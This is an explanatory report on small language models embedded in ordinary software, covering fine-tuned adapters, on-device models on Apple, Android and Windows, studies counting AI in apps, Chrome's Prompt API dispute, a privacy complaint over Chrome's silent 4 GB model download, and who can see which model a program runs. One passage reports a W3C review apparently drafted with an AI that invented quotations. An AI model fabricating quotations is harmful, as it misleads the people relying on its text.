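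The company can keep some merchants, countries and months out of the training data and test on them separately. It should also test the model on the software that will serve it. When Huang and colleagues moved their models to a commercial hosting service, most scores barely changed, but two versions of one model lost 2.7 and 5.1 points.

### Every conversion creates a new model

Once the expense company has trained its adapter, it has a model that exists nowhere else, so published test results for the base model may be a poor guide to how the new one behaves. In the Mastercard study, one model with 0.8 billion parameters scored 2.5% with a particular prompt before fine-tuning and 94.6% afterwards. Fine-tuning can also make a model worse, for instance by weakening its safeguards.

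The company has little reason to publish the adapter, because competitors could copy the work that went into it and it may retain traces of customers' receipts. An outsider might learn the name of the base model but still be unable to test the fine-tuned model that sorts the receipts. The company now produces models as well as software, though it may not think of itself as a model producer.

If the company retrains once a month, it creates 12 models a year for this feature alone, and a separate adapter for each task would multiply that number. Keeping track of them takes deliberate effort. For the Mastercard model in production, the record available to Huang and colleagues included its answers but not the adapter, the exact version of the base model or the settings used to run it. They could recalculate the model's scores but could not independently confirm its rank. To find out why its program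 misfiled a receipt last March, the expense company would need to have saved the base model, adapter, prompt and settings in use that day.

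## How widely are small models already built into software?

Fine-tuning makes sense for a company that sorts a million receipts a day, but a developer with a smaller product can use a model that Apple, Google or Microsoft has already put on the customer's device. These companies publish much more about which devices can run their models than about how often software uses them, so the best evidence on use comes from researchers' own counts of apps.

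### What the platforms offer

Developers reach each of these models through an *application programming interface* (API), a set of commands that one program uses to request work from another.

| | Apple | Android | Windows and Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 3 billion parameters; the most capable devices also run one with 20 billion | Gemini Nano; version 4 has about 2 or 4 billion effective parameters | Phi Silica in Windows, 3.3 billion; Phi-4-mini in Edge, 3.8 billion |
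| Eligible devices | iPhone 15 Pro, iPhone 16 and later, iPads and Macs with an M1 chip or later | 66 phones and tablets for at least some features; seven phones for version 4 | Copilot+ PCs for Phi Silica; computers with enough graphics memory for Edge |
| What the developer does | Checks that the model is available, opens a session and sends a prompt | Calls a ready-made feature or sends a prompt | Calls an API in Windows or in the browser |
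| Published usage figure | Examples of apps, but no total | Over 140 million devices | None known |

Apple released its current models to the public with iOS 27 on 14 September 2026 (Hall, 2026, *iOS 27 now available*). Its AI features need up to 8 gigabytes of storage, or up to 14 on the most capable devices, according to its support site. Apple's best on-device model, which has 20 billion parameters, also needs 12 gigabytes of memory. The basic iPhone 17, released the previous autumn, has only 8 (MacRumors, 2026, *Apple's Most Powerful On-Device AI Now Requires iPhone 17 Pro*), so it cannot run that model.

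An eligible device may still have no working model. Create with Swift's *Exploring the Foundation Models framework* tells developers to check that the model is available before using it, because the owner may have switched off Apple's AI features or the model may still be downloading. The features also don't work on devices bought in mainland China.

On Android, a system service called AICore runs Gemini Nano, and every app on the phone shares the same copy. Google's *Overview of the ML Kit GenAI APIs* lists ready-made features for summarising, proofreading, rewriting, describing images and transcribing speech. In an example from InfoQ (2025), the developer only has to declare that the input is an English article and the output should be one bullet point, then pass in the text.

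None of these features sorts receipts, so the expense company would have to write its own prompt. Google supports custom prompts on 60 of the 66 devices it listed in mid-2026, and the six exceptions include all three of Samsung's Galaxy S25 phones. The company would need a second model on a server for employees whose phones don't support custom prompts. A small model on one employee's phone might sort her lunch receipt while her colleague's receipt goes to a data centre, and both would see the same form.

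Google also limits how apps use the shared model. An app can use it only while the app is open on the screen, so the expense program couldn't sort a backlog of receipts overnight. An app gets one error if it makes too many requests in a short time and another if it uses up its longer-term battery allowance. These limits partly make up for the vendor's weak incentive to spare the user's battery.

Gemini Nano 4, the newest version, reaches very few people so far. *Want Google's smartest Gemini features?* (Keverenge, 2026) reported in late August that Google listed only seven phones for it, four from the Pixel 11 series and three Samsung foldables. Android Authority describes two variants, Fast and Full. Google offered developers early access to the underlying models, Gemma 4 E2B and E4B, whose names refer to their 2 and 4 billion "effective" parameters. That count leaves out some stored parameters,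 so the files are larger than the names suggest.

Developers don't have to do much to move to the new version. According to Google's *Gemini Nano*, AICore keeps the model up to date, and Chou and Chang (2026) promised in *Announcing Gemma 4 in the AICore Developer Preview* that code written for Gemma 4 would work automatically on phones with Gemini Nano 4.

Microsoft announced Phi Silica in 2024 for Copilot+ PCs, a class of Windows computers with a dedicated AI chip. Edge has its own small model, which web pages can use much as they can use Gemini Nano in Chrome. In the spring of 2026, developers still had to turn on an experimental setting to try it.

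### Devices are easier to count than uses

The clearest published figure comes from Google. In April, McCullough (2026) wrote in *Gemma 4* that Gemini Nano was available on over 140 million devices. Google has put the number of active Android devices at over 3 billion since 2021, so the model was available on fewer than 5% of them.

The figure also doesn't measure how much anyone uses the model. It would be 140 million whether no owner had ever opened a feature that calls Gemini Nano or every phone made 100 calls a day.

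In September 2025, the month its framework reached the public, Apple named 21 apps that used it. Streaks sorts to-do items into categories, Vocabulary groups saved words by theme, and VLLO suggests background music for videos. The model is easier to overlook in these apps than in others such as Agenda, which answers questions about the user's notes. The examples are good evidence that ordinary software uses small models, but Apple chose them to promote its framework, so they are poor evidence of how much software does.

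The most widely used built-in models may be in the platform companies' own apps. Installing the new operating system on an eligible device automatically adds Apple's AI features, including categories in Reminders, suggested file names in Finder and summaries of notifications. A phone could summarize notifications dozens of times a day even if its owner has never installed an AI app.

Apple doesn't say in its list which model each feature uses, but it marks several features, such as photo editing, with a warning about daily limits. Apple sets those limits on certain features that rely on its servers. Suggested file names and notification summaries have no such warning, so they probably run on the device.

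### Two studies of Android apps

In *LLMs in Mobile Apps*, Hau, Hassan and Zhou (2025) examined 149 open-source Android apps that use language models. They found the apps by searching GitHub, a website where developers store and share code.

Researchers searched the names, descriptions and discussions of projects for 33 keywords, such as "gpt" and "gemini". The search returned 89,170 projects, which automatic filters cut to 622 that appeared to be genuine Android apps. The researchers then checked the apps by hand and found that only 132 of the 518 in English used a language model. 340 did not, often because the keyword was an ordinary word such as "palm" or "falcon", or because a user had mentioned GPT while asking for help. A count based on keywords alone would have been several times too high.

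The other search started with projects whose owners had labelled them as Android software, and looked for the keywords inside the code. It found a language model in 46 of 12,063 apps, including 17 that the first search had missed. That rate, about 0.4%, is the closest the study comes to estimating how common language models were. It is probably too low for newly written software, since many of the apps must have been several years old.

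The researchers found that 132 of the 149 apps, or 89%, sent their text to a provider's API over the internet. They recorded OpenAI models in 111 apps and Google models in 41, with some apps using both. They listed only four apps, less than 3%, under "local model".

These apps don't represent commercial software well. Most were chatbots, at least half had a single contributor, and the median project had eight stars, GitHub's equivalent of a "like". The study came out in February 2025, before Apple opened its on-device model to other developers. At that time, developers who wanted a local model usually had to supply the weights and the software to run them, which likely helps explain why so few tried.

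*LM-Scout* (Ibrahim, Tuncay and colleagues, 2025) also covered closed-source apps, because it started from Google's Play Store. The researchers first searched the store for terms such as "chatbot" and "digital assistant", followed its links to similar apps, and added popular apps they had read about in the news. They also trained a classifier to predict from an app's description whether it used a language model. The classifier flagged 3,859 apps in a large research archive, and they checked by hand those with more than a million downloads.

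Researchers collected 181 apps that used language models, and later scanned 2,950 apps with an automated tool. They found that many apps failed to protect their language models against misuse by outsiders.

Neither number measures how common language models are. The researchers picked the 181 apps because they used a language model, and 2,950 is the number of apps they scanned. Their tool looked for security flaws, so an app with a well-protected model would add nothing to its count, just like an app with no model. The study does confirm that some popular commercial apps used language models by early 2025, including a travel app that plans trips.

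### How the receipt sorter escapes both counts

If the expense company's app sends each photograph to the company's own server, which then calls the model, the app on the employee's phone contains neither a model nor the address of a model provider. The app's code is private, so a search of GitHub would not find it. If its app store page advertises "automatic receipt scanning" without mentioning AI, a search of descriptions would probably miss it too. Both studies could therefore miss the program even if it made a million model calls a day.

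Some of this software would be easier to find through package registries, the sites from which developers download ready-made code. Closed-source developers use the same packages as everyone else, so download counts would include some of their work. But download counts are a poor measure of how many programs use a package. Many companies have automatic systems that download every package again each time they rebuild a program, so one company that rebuilds often can produce thousands of downloads. A developer may also try a package and never release anything that uses it.

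It would also be hard to tell small models from large ones by counting packages. The same OpenAI package, for example, can call the company's largest model or its smallest, and developers switch between them by changing the model name in the code.

Apple's framework now has the same problem, because developers can also use it to call server models. A scan of the App Store could find every app that contains the framework and still not establish how many use a small model.

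Cost also no longer gives some developers a reason to choose the small on-device model over a server model. In a June press release, Apple (2026) announced that developers in its small-business programme could use its server models without paying for the calls if their apps had fewer than 2 million first-time downloads in total.

### Where a model runs and how large it is

It is reasonable to treat the four apps with a local model as users of small models, since a phone or a home computer can't run a very large one. The 132 apps that called a provider may use large or small models, because providers host both.

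Gemini-1.5-Flash-8B, the model behind the $0.07 price in the receipt sorter's bill, runs in Google's data centres but still counts as small, so a vendor that calls it is part of the shift to small models. OpenAI, whose models appear in three-quarters of the 149 apps, generally doesn't publish its models' parameter counts, so outsiders can't tell how many of its cheaper *mini* and *nano* models would fit on a laptop.

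So the share of small models among the 149 apps could be as low as 3% or much higher. The study is better evidence of where models run. In early 2025, open-source developers overwhelmingly preferred to call models hosted on someone else's computers.

Public statements often blur the same distinction. In a June 2026 statement about the App Store, Apple (2026) described AI as "an increasingly integral part of how apps are experienced". Its examples ranged from fitness apps with on-device intelligence to productivity tools that use "powerful, cloud-based AI models". A combined count of both kinds of app would be a reasonable measure of interest in AI, but we could learn little from it about small models.

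### Why business surveys miss purchased software

Businesses can be surveyed about their use of AI without access to anyone's code, but the results vary widely. The US Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of American firms whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. In the summer of 2025, when the question was about using AI to produce goods or services, between 9% and 10% said yes. In a survey the consulting firm McKinsey published in March 2025, 78% of respondents said their organisations used AI in at least one business function.

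Most of this gap comes from who was surveyed and what they were asked. The Census sample represents American employers, most of which are small, whereas McKinsey surveys managers and other staff around the world, many of them at large companies. McKinsey would count a firm as a user if its marketing team drafted emails with a chat assistant, but the firm's owner might well have told the Census Bureau that it didn't use AI to produce its goods. The Bureau has since widened its question to cover any business function, and the reported rate rose.

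Even a wider question works only if respondents know the answer. Suppose 100 employers use the expense program, and staff at 10 of them also use a chat assistant. If all the employers answer honestly but none has been told about the receipt sorter, 10 will say they use AI. The survey result will be 10%, although a language model processes expenses at all 100.

This undercount should grow as built-in models spread. An employer that buys a chat assistant signs a contract and trains its staff, but it may not notice when a vendor adds a model to software it already owns, especially if the price and the screens stay the same. Adoption through purchased software could therefore rise steeply while survey results barely changed.

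Surveys of AI use leave out hidden use of small models, but they count people who use very large models through chat assistants. These errors don't cancel out, and the surveys mostly measure something other than the use of small models.

A better method would be to ask software vendors which of their products call a language model, how large the model is and where it runs. Vendors know most of this, though those using an outside provider may not know the model's size. Many would want to keep their choice of model from competitors, so a voluntary survey might get few replies.

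### How much of the shift has happened?

The NVIDIA researchers' estimates of 40% to 70% covered only the calls that *could* move to small models. Showing that such a shift was under way would require knowing small models' share of all model calls at two different dates. None of the figures from the platforms, app studies or surveys provides that share for any date.

The supply of small models has clearly grown. Before 2025, developers who wanted a language model on a customer's iPhone had to supply their own. By October 2026, anyone writing software for a recent iPhone or Mac could use Apple's model for free, and Google's was available on well over 100 million Android devices. Named examples confirm that ordinary apps already use these models for small jobs.

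It is much less clear that small models are replacing large ones. Many of the documented features, such as Streaks' automatic categories, are new, so they may have added model calls without replacing any calls to large models. Some companies have switched, as Mastercard's work on transaction records suggests, but those that tried a small model and went back to a large one have less reason to write about it.

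Hosted small models are cheap, so vendors probably already use them heavily for routine work, and I expect the true number of built-in models to be well above what these counts have found. But I am inferring this from price, and the claim that small models now do most of the routine language work in software is still a forecast.

Better figures are technically possible. Providers bill by model and by token, so they already know how many calls each of their models receives. On Android, AICore has to track each app's use of the shared model to enforce its limits. Google could probably use similar records to publish how many apps call Gemini Nano in a month, without revealing what any of them used it for.

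## What happened when Chrome put a language model on users' computers?

Google's Chrome browser downloads Gemini Nano, a file of about 4 gigabytes, to computers that can run it. Since May 2026, ordinary web pages have been able to send requests to that model. Chrome is a well-documented case of how a model gets onto a device and how much say the owner has, because its engineers debate new features on public mailing lists and one user kept a detailed record of the model's arrival.

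### From browser features to web pages

Google announced in May 2024 that it would put Gemini Nano into desktop Chrome, at first for its own features such as "Help me write", which drafts text in web forms. It then began to open the model to outside developers, starting with those who write extensions (small add-on programs).

The *Prompt API* extends this access to web pages, which can use it to send the browser's model any prompt and read the answer. In April 2025, Domenic Denicola, the Google engineer who designed it, announced a prototype for web pages in *Intent to Prototype*. On 16 May he requested an *origin trial* in *Intent to Experiment*. An origin trial lets registered websites use an unfinished feature with ordinary visitors. Another engineer approved the request the same day.

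The trial began in August 2025, two months after Google released the API to all extension developers. On 1 April 2026, *Intent to Ship* (Bogadi, 2026) proposed releasing the API to every website in Chrome 148. The proposal needed three approvals from the "API owners", the engineers who decide what goes into Chrome's engine, and received them within a week. Rick Byers (2026), who gave the third approval, wrote on 1 May that Chrome 148 would reach all users of the standard version within days.

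### How a page calls the model

The expense company could use the Prompt API in a web version of its program. When an employee uploads a receipt and clicks "Add", the page's code first calls `LanguageModel.availability()`, which returns "unavailable", "downloadable", "downloading" or "available".

The model is unavailable on computers that don't meet the storage and memory requirements given earlier. Google also requires an internet connection without a data limit, and either a Chromebook Plus or a computer running Windows 10 or 11, macOS 13 or later, or Linux. As of May 2026, Chrome on phones didn't support the API.

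If the result is "downloadable", the page can call `LanguageModel.create()`, which fetches the model and loads it into memory. Chrome allows this only if the user has recently interacted with the page, according to *Prompt API* on MDN, Mozilla's developer documentation site. The interaction doesn't have to concern AI, so clicking a button marked "Add" is enough.

The code then sends the receipt's text with the six permitted categories, much as it would with Apple's framework, and fills in "Meals". It also has to declare which languages it expects. In May 2026 Google accepted only English, Spanish and Japanese, so the company couldn't declare German for a hotel bill from Berlin.

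The website's developers decide how much of this the employee sees. Google advises them to show the progress of the download, which would take almost 11 minutes at 50 megabits a second. But the web designer Matthias Ott, in *lazy and prompt*, points out that a site can send prompts to the model without asking the user's permission. Once the file is downloaded, every other site can use the same copy, and the employee may notice only a busier processor.

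Denicola expected developers to send requests to a server when a computer couldn't run the model, much as the expense company would for some Android phones.

### Google's reasons

The main advantages of a model on the device, which MDN also lists, are that sensitive data can stay on the computer, the model works offline, and developers avoid the cost and delay of calling an outside service. Bogadi adds that sharing one model across websites uses less of users' bandwidth and disk space than having a separate model for each.

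The last argument depends on how many such websites a person uses. If each site would otherwise supply its own 1.5-gigabyte model, Chrome's 4-gigabyte file saves space for anyone who uses at least three. Someone who uses no such sites and none of Chrome's own AI features gets no benefit from the file.

The privacy argument is sound for the model call itself, but the page still has the receipt and can send it to the company's server for other reasons. Chrome's current version processes the data locally, but the API doesn't guarantee this. In a post on his site, Domenic Denicola explains that he wanted to let other browsers answer the same calls with a model in a data centre.

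Chrome also does not use a model that the operating system already supplies, so a recent Mac can hold both Apple's model and Google's. According to minutes in W3C TAG's *Prompt API* (2025), one reviewer understood that Google wanted to avoid leaks between websites, because an operating system's model might not keep requests from different sites separate.

### A review that went wrong, and a second one

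The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) develops standards for the web, and its Technical Architecture Group (TAG) reviews proposals for new features. The TAG published its first review of the Prompt API on 26 August 2025. The review criticised the lack of consistent behaviour across browsers and warned that websites might exploit visitors' computers. But it also attributed sentences to Google's proposal that the proposal didn't contain.

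Denicola replied the same day. He listed the review's errors, including a claim that the API couldn't enforce a format for answers, and suggested that an AI system had invented the quotations. The next day the TAG withdrew the review and apologised for its inaccuracy.

The second review, which Marcos Cáceres (2025) posted for the TAG in November, is much more careful. The group could not agree on a verdict and encouraged further exploration, so it was not an opponent, but its members agreed on a long list of concerns.

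One concern was that developers would write prompts for a particular model and get poor results from any other. A small browser company might then have to license a commercial model to compete, and the members disagreed about whether that would be acceptable.

The group also discussed the cost of computing. They thought it was reasonable for a hobby site with no income to use its visitors' computers, but inappropriate for a wealthy site that already makes money by showing its visitors advertisements. The expense company would be closer to the wealthy site, since employers already pay for its program.

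The TAG also objected to letting websites start the download and watch its progress. Two sites that saw the download at the same percentage could tell they had the same visitor. The TAG suggested that the browser itself ask the user, with a message beginning "This site wants to download a 4 GB model onto your device".

Google fixed the problems that would be hard to fix later. It renamed several functions and left out of the web version two settings that control how the model picks its next token, because other browsers' models might not support them. Byers counted 14 open issues from the TAG's review and agreed with the Chrome team that those still unresolved need not delay the release. He thought it was fine to disagree with the TAG because its own members couldn't agree. Google released Chrome 148 without the question to the user that the TAG had suggested.

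### The other browsers

Most web users depend on one of three browser engines, which turn a page's code into what appears on the screen. Chrome and Microsoft Edge use Blink, whose development Google leads. Firefox uses Mozilla's Gecko, and Safari uses Apple's WebKit.

Bogadi recorded Mozilla's position as negative in April 2026. CyberInsider reported that Mozilla's Jake Archibald warned of "severe negative consequences" for compatibility between browsers. He also objected that developers must accept Google's policy on prohibited uses of generative AI, which in places prohibits more than the law does. Ott shares this concern. A site owner doesn't normally have to accept one company's rules to use a web feature.

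WebKit had taken no position on the API in April, according to Bogadi. By August, MDN listed two browser vendors as opponents without naming them, and Ott writes that the developers of both other browser engines explicitly oppose the API.

Microsoft's position is the most revealing, because its engineers had helped build the API and contributed the part that enforces the format of answers. On 30 April 2026, Alex Russell of the Edge team asked Google to consider turning the API off in Chrome 148 and returning to a trial. He apologised for the late request. He worried mainly that applications relying on a model with no stated version would break, and Microsoft's experiments suggested that a different model might not handle images and sound compatibly. He also saw little public evidence that developers wanted the API.

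Reilly Grant replied for the Chrome team that the browser should choose the model, so that users need only one. He was reluctant to reveal the model's version because developers might then write code for particular versions instead of checking what the model can do. Chrome had already moved from the second version of Gemini Nano to the third during the trial, though Grant conceded that the trial had few users.

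Byers argued that it was too late to turn the feature off, because Google normally does that at this stage only in emergencies. On 4 May, Russell announced that Edge would turn it off in its own release.

Both sides had a point. Code that worked only with Gemini Nano would strengthen Google's hold on the web, and finding out how often that happens would do less harm during a trial than after a full release. But a trial with few users may never produce the evidence Russell wanted.

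The tests available in April couldn't settle the question. Mike Wasserman of the Chrome team ran 95 relevant tests by hand and 90 passed, but they mostly check whether the API's functions behave correctly. Two browsers could both pass even if one filed a receipt under "meals" and the other filed it under "client entertainment". Denicola recommends either fixed answer formats, which wouldn't make the browsers choose the same category, or tasks such as image captions, where some variation is acceptable.

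On 22 May, after two meetings, the API owners agreed that there was "significant cause for concern" about compatibility. They left the API in place and asked the Chrome team what it could deliver within three to six months, or by late November 2026 at the latest. They suggested an open set of tests based on real uses, a willingness to change the API even if some sites break, an open-source version that performs about as well as Chrome's, and public reports of problems after each model change.

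### The file on Hanff's Mac

The standards dispute was about what web pages could do with the model. On 4 May 2026, Alexander Hanff, a privacy researcher outside the standards groups, drew attention to the file itself with a complaint on his site, That Privacy Guy, titled *Google Chrome silently installs a 4 GB AI model on your device*.

He had created a new Chrome profile on a Mac on 23 April for an automated privacy audit of 100 websites. His software opened a page, waited five minutes and moved on to the next, and nobody touched the keyboard or mouse. Six days later, he noticed that the profile contained 4 gigabytes of model weights.

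macOS keeps its own log of changes to files. It recorded that Chrome created a folder named OptGuideOnDeviceModel on the afternoon of 24 April and moved a file named weights.bin into it 14 minutes and 28 seconds later. Chrome's own records on the same machine gave a matching version number. They also contained a measurement of the computer's graphics memory and the result of one test of the model. Apart from a slip over the day of the week (he has a Tuesday, but it was a Friday), his account of the download is precise and the separate records support each other.

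The Prompt API almost certainly did not cause this download. Chrome 148 had not yet reached general release, and although some sites could already use the API in the trial, they could not have started the download without a click or other user interaction. Hanff attributes the download to an internal Chrome switch named OnDeviceModelBackgroundDownload, which fetches the model for the browser's own features. Google tells developers that Chrome downloads the model the first time a site uses the API, but Chrome evidently downloads it in other circumstances too.

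Hanff's claim that the file returns after deletion has weaker support. He relies on several reports from Windows users and infers from how Chrome keeps its records that a Mac would behave the same way. He doesn't describe deleting the file and seeing it come back. The reports may well be right, because a program that regularly checks for missing components will normally replace one that the user has deleted.

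He also estimates that delivering the file once to each computer emits between 6,000 and 60,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide, assuming 0.06 kilograms per download and between 100 million and 1 billion downloads. The range of downloads is a guess because Google doesn't publish how many computers receive the model.

### Turning the model off

The available controls do different things, and some are open only to administrators or website owners.

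| Control | Who can use it | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting the file | The user | Frees the space, but Chrome reportedly downloads the file again |
| Chrome's on-device AI setting | The user, if that version of Chrome shows it | Reportedly stops the file from returning |
| `GenAILocalFoundationalModelSettings` | An organisation's administrator | Stops the download, so web pages can't use the model either |
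| `BuiltInAIAPIsEnabled` | An organisation's administrator | Stops web pages from using built-in AI, but Chrome's own features can still use the model |
| The `language-model` permission | The website's owner | Stops that site, or other sites' content embedded in it, from using the Prompt API |

Bogadi describes the two administrator policies. An employer that sets only the second may still have the file on its computers, because Chrome's own features need it.

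Home users have fewer options, and sources disagree about them. Hanff writes that the file stays deleted only if the user changes an experimental setting, uses a tool meant for companies or removes Chrome. TweakTown's *Google Chrome silently downloads a 4GB AI model on your PC* reports that turning the feature off in Chrome's settings is enough. Hanff's evidence helps explain the disagreement. On his Mac, he found a second switch that makes the on-device AI section of the settings visible, and Google had tied that switch to the same rollout as the download. A user could therefore have a way to turn the feature off, but probably wouldn't look for it before the file arrived.

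Turning off the local model can also send more data off users' computers. Suppose an employer blocks the model because it doesn't want AI to process its staff's receipts. The expense program then sends each receipt to a model on a server instead.

### The complaint under European privacy law

Hanff's main legal argument rests on Article 5(3) of the European Union's ePrivacy Directive, the rule behind cookie banners. The article requires consent before anyone stores information on a user's device, unless the storage is strictly necessary for an online service that the user has explicitly requested. He argues that Google stored 4 gigabytes of data without consent and that Chrome works without it.

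The consent rule can apply to model weights even though they are not personal data. The EU's Court of Justice held in its 2019 Planet49 judgment that the rule protects the device whether or not the stored information is personal. The harder question is what the user has requested. Google could argue that someone who installs a browser requests the whole product, including AI features that warn of scams. That argument would be hard to defend for a profile in which nobody had used any feature, and interpreting a request so broadly would let a software company avoid the consent rule by calling any file part of its product.

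He also alleges breaches of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which requires companies to process personal data transparently and to collect no more of it than they need. This claim seems weaker because it depends either on treating Chrome's measurements of the computer's hardware as personal data or on what happens later when someone uses the model.

These are one researcher's professional opinions, and only a regulator or court could turn them into a finding. In a later post, Hanff disputed public responses to his report and argued that an off switch can't replace consent in advance. His proposed remedy is close to what the TAG suggested six months earlier. Chrome would ask before downloading the model, or wait until someone first used a feature that needed it, and would treat a deletion as final.

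### AI Mode used a different model

When Hanff examined Chrome 147, its most visible AI feature was a button in the address bar labelled "AI Mode", which sent users' questions to Google's servers. Someone who had just found a language model on their disk might reasonably have assumed that the button used that model and that their questions stayed on the computer.

According to Hanff, the local model powered less prominent features, such as "Help me write", page summaries and suggestions for grouping tabs. He suggests that Google used the model file as cover for a service that runs on its servers. His evidence shows that users could easily confuse the local model with that service, but not that Google intended them to.

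AI Mode and the model file also had separate controls, so turning off or removing one did not affect the other. The names of the file, weights.bin, and its folder did not show which features used it. To find out whether a particular sentence had left the computer, a user would have had to look up each feature separately.

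## Who can tell that a model is running inside a program?

Alexander Hanff examined his Mac's disk and learned that Chrome had put a model on it. To oversee a model, an observer also needs to know which version is running, what text goes in and out, and what the program does with the answer.

The table below covers these four questions for the receipt sorter when the vendor hasn't announced its model. We assume that an outside provider trained the model it offers, and that a vendor running the model on its own server or shipping the weights started from a model another company had published.

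| Observer | Outside provider | Vendor's own server | Model from the operating system or browser | Weights shipped with the program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model producer | Model: yes. Version: yes. Text: yes. Use: no. | None of the four | Model: usually. Version: yes. Text: no. Use: no. | None of the four |
| Software vendor | Model: yes. Version: by name only. Text: yes. Use: yes. | All four | Model: yes. Version: sometimes. Text: only if the program reports it. Use: yes. | Model: yes. Version: yes. Text: only if the program reports it. Use: yes. |
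| Deployer | Model: if told. Version: if told. Text: all but the instructions. Use: yes. | Same as for an outside provider | Model: if told, or sometimes from device settings. Version: sometimes. Text: all but the instructions. Use: yes. | Model: if told, or by finding the file. Version: from the file. Text: all but the instructions. Use: yes. |
| User | Model: if told. Version: if told. Text: all but the instructions. Use: in part. | Same as for an outside provider | Same as the deployer, but use only in part | Same as the deployer, but use only in part |
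| Regulator | All four, on request | All four, on request | Model and version: by testing a device. Text and use: on request. | Model and version: by examining the program. Text and use: on request. |

Only a vendor that runs the model on its own server can answer all four questions without relying on anyone else. When the model runs on a phone, there may be no record of the prompts anywhere, because neither the producer nor the vendor receives a copy by default.

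A regulator with the power to demand documents could get most of its answers from the vendor, but it would first need a reason to ask. It couldn't get last year's prompts if nobody had kept them.

### How an employer loses sight of a model

Suppose the employer reviewed the expense program before buying it in 2023, when the program matched merchants against a fixed list. Two years later, the vendor replaced the list with a language model in a routine update. The review the employer has on file now describes software that its staff no longer use.

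Minard and Mellendorf (2026), in *Hidden Intelligence*, write that AI often reaches companies through updates and default settings, outside any purchasing review. They work for Crowe, a consultancy that sells help with this problem, and they don't give a dated example. Windows Latest's *Windows 11's Text and image generation privacy page* (2026) reports a case in which Microsoft force-installed an AI-powered photo app on companies' PCs, then admitted that the rollout had gone further than it intended.

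The new model may also come from a company the employer has never dealt with. On 9 July 2026, Microsoft (2026) told Microsoft 365 administrators that OpenAI would become a *subprocessor*, a company that handles customers' data on a supplier's behalf. It would turn on models run by OpenAI for eligible customers on 24 July unless an administrator opted out. Microsoft had already added Anthropic's models to some features by default in January, and Berry (2026) warned in *Data Risks* that the data would go to data centres outside Microsoft's control.

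These are large models in a product that Microsoft openly sells as AI, and Microsoft notified its direct customers. But if the expense company received a similar notice from its own supplier, the employer would hear about it only if the expense company passed it on. People interviewed for *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026), a study of critical infrastructure, said they could see little of such changes further up the supply chain.

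Knowing the model's name wouldn't tell you who handles the receipts either, because Microsoft offers GPT-5.6 both on OpenAI's machines and on its own. The opt-out covers only the version that OpenAI runs.

### When the name stays and the model changes

A vendor can lose track of which model its software uses when the provider replaces the model but keeps the name. In May 2025, Google announced in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview* that the model name ending in 03-25, for 25 March, now pointed to the version of 6 May. Google presented this as a convenience, because developers would get the improved model without changing their code.

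Many developers were furious. The forum post *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction* argued that a date in a model's name promises a fixed version. One developer in the thread said requests that used to take 20 seconds now took more than five minutes. Others replied that Google had labelled the model a preview and warned that previews could change. That is a reasonable defence of Google's terms, but it doesn't help a developer who tested one model and is now running another.

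Developers could at least detect the change. One posted the technical record that Google had returned with an answer. It listed the May model, although the program had asked for the March one. A vendor that saved these records could later work out which version had sorted which receipts. In a later thread, *Has version 05-06 of 2.5pro been deprecated?*, a reply confirmed that the May name had been redirected too.

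Such records are useful only if the provider is honest. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) considers a provider that advertises a model with 70 billion parameters but secretly serves one with 8 billion. The customer receives only text, and perhaps some probabilities, so it can't inspect the model directly. *Relays*, services that forward requests to another company's model, add another party that could swap the model. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) tests a method for detecting relays that do this.

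A provider could also use the cheaper model for only some answers, which no customer could detect from a single response. The method in *API-TAIL* (2026) collects many responses and counts those that would be unusual for the advertised model, after allowing for legitimate differences in how providers run it. In tests on 26 honest services, the method raised false alarms at most 6.9% of the time. When a different model wrote 10% of the responses, the method had at least a 69% chance of detecting the substitution in 13 of 16 test settings.

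This is encouraging, but 10% of the expense company's traffic is 100,000 receipts a day. The company would probably also have to send special test prompts, since there is little to analyse in an answer that is just one of six labels.

### When a copy loses its parent's name

A vendor that fine-tunes a model can give the result any name it likes. In March 2026, Cursor, a company that makes software for programmers, released a coding model called Composer 2. Cursor didn't mention that it had built the model from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) reports that the origin became public within two days, after Kimi employees examined the model. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) credits the discovery to users who spotted references to Kimi.

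Cursor said that only about a quarter of the computing used to make the final model came from Kimi, and that it had a commercial licence through a partner. One of Cursor's founders called the omission "a miss".

Composer 2 is a large model, and Cursor had over a million daily users, many of them programmers with the skills to investigate. People are much less curious about a model that sorts receipts. If researchers warned of a flaw in the model it was built from, the employer would have no way to know that the warning applied to its expense program.

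### When the call never leaves the device

An IT department that monitors its network may notice a program contacting a model provider, but it can't notice a call that stays on one device. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) makes this point about local models in general, which produce no external traffic. Chrome downloads its model over the network once, but later calls to the model stay on the device.

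The operating system can make up for some of this. Windows 11 has a settings page that lists apps and their recent requests for text and image generation from the models Windows provides. According to *See Text and Image Generation Recent Activity by Apps in Windows 11*, the record covers the last seven days. Microsoft also requires apps that use its image models to declare that use in a file supplied with the app, so an inspector could check for it without running the app. Neither measure would reveal an expense program that ships its own weights.

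In August 2026, a screenshot of that page drew millions of views as supposed proof that Windows was secretly running AI and slowing down games. Windows Latest pointed out that the list showed which apps were allowed to use the models. The page recorded zero requests, but in a section further down that Windows collapses by default, which made it easy to mistake permission for use.

### What producers see, and why it ends with a download

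A producer that runs its own model for customers processes every request, so it can check requests for misuse as they arrive. For example, its software might detect an attempt to write malware and block the answer. The producer can also suspend a customer's account. If it suspended the expense company's account, a million calls a day would fail until the company appealed or switched to another model.

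Some business customers don't want a provider to keep their prompts. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) notes that cloud providers had begun to offer some of these customers a service without logs, while still monitoring for abuse in real time, though Google's version kept logs for 72 hours. A provider can therefore catch misuse without keeping a long-term archive, but it will have little information to give anyone who investigates a mistake months later.

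Misuse monitoring also does little to catch ordinary errors. Misfiling a lunch as client entertainment doesn't break any provider's rules. The provider doesn't see what the expense program does with the label, and it may not know which employer the receipt came from.

Once a producer publishes a model's weights, it loses even this view. The expense company can download the weights and run the model on its own server without contacting the producer again, so the producer has no requests to check and no account to suspend. The site that hosts the weights may count downloads, but download counts are a poor guide to use, as they are for software packages. The producer can forbid certain uses in the licence, but it can't enforce the licence until it learns of a violation. It can also publish a corrected version, but it can't replace the copies that other people already have.

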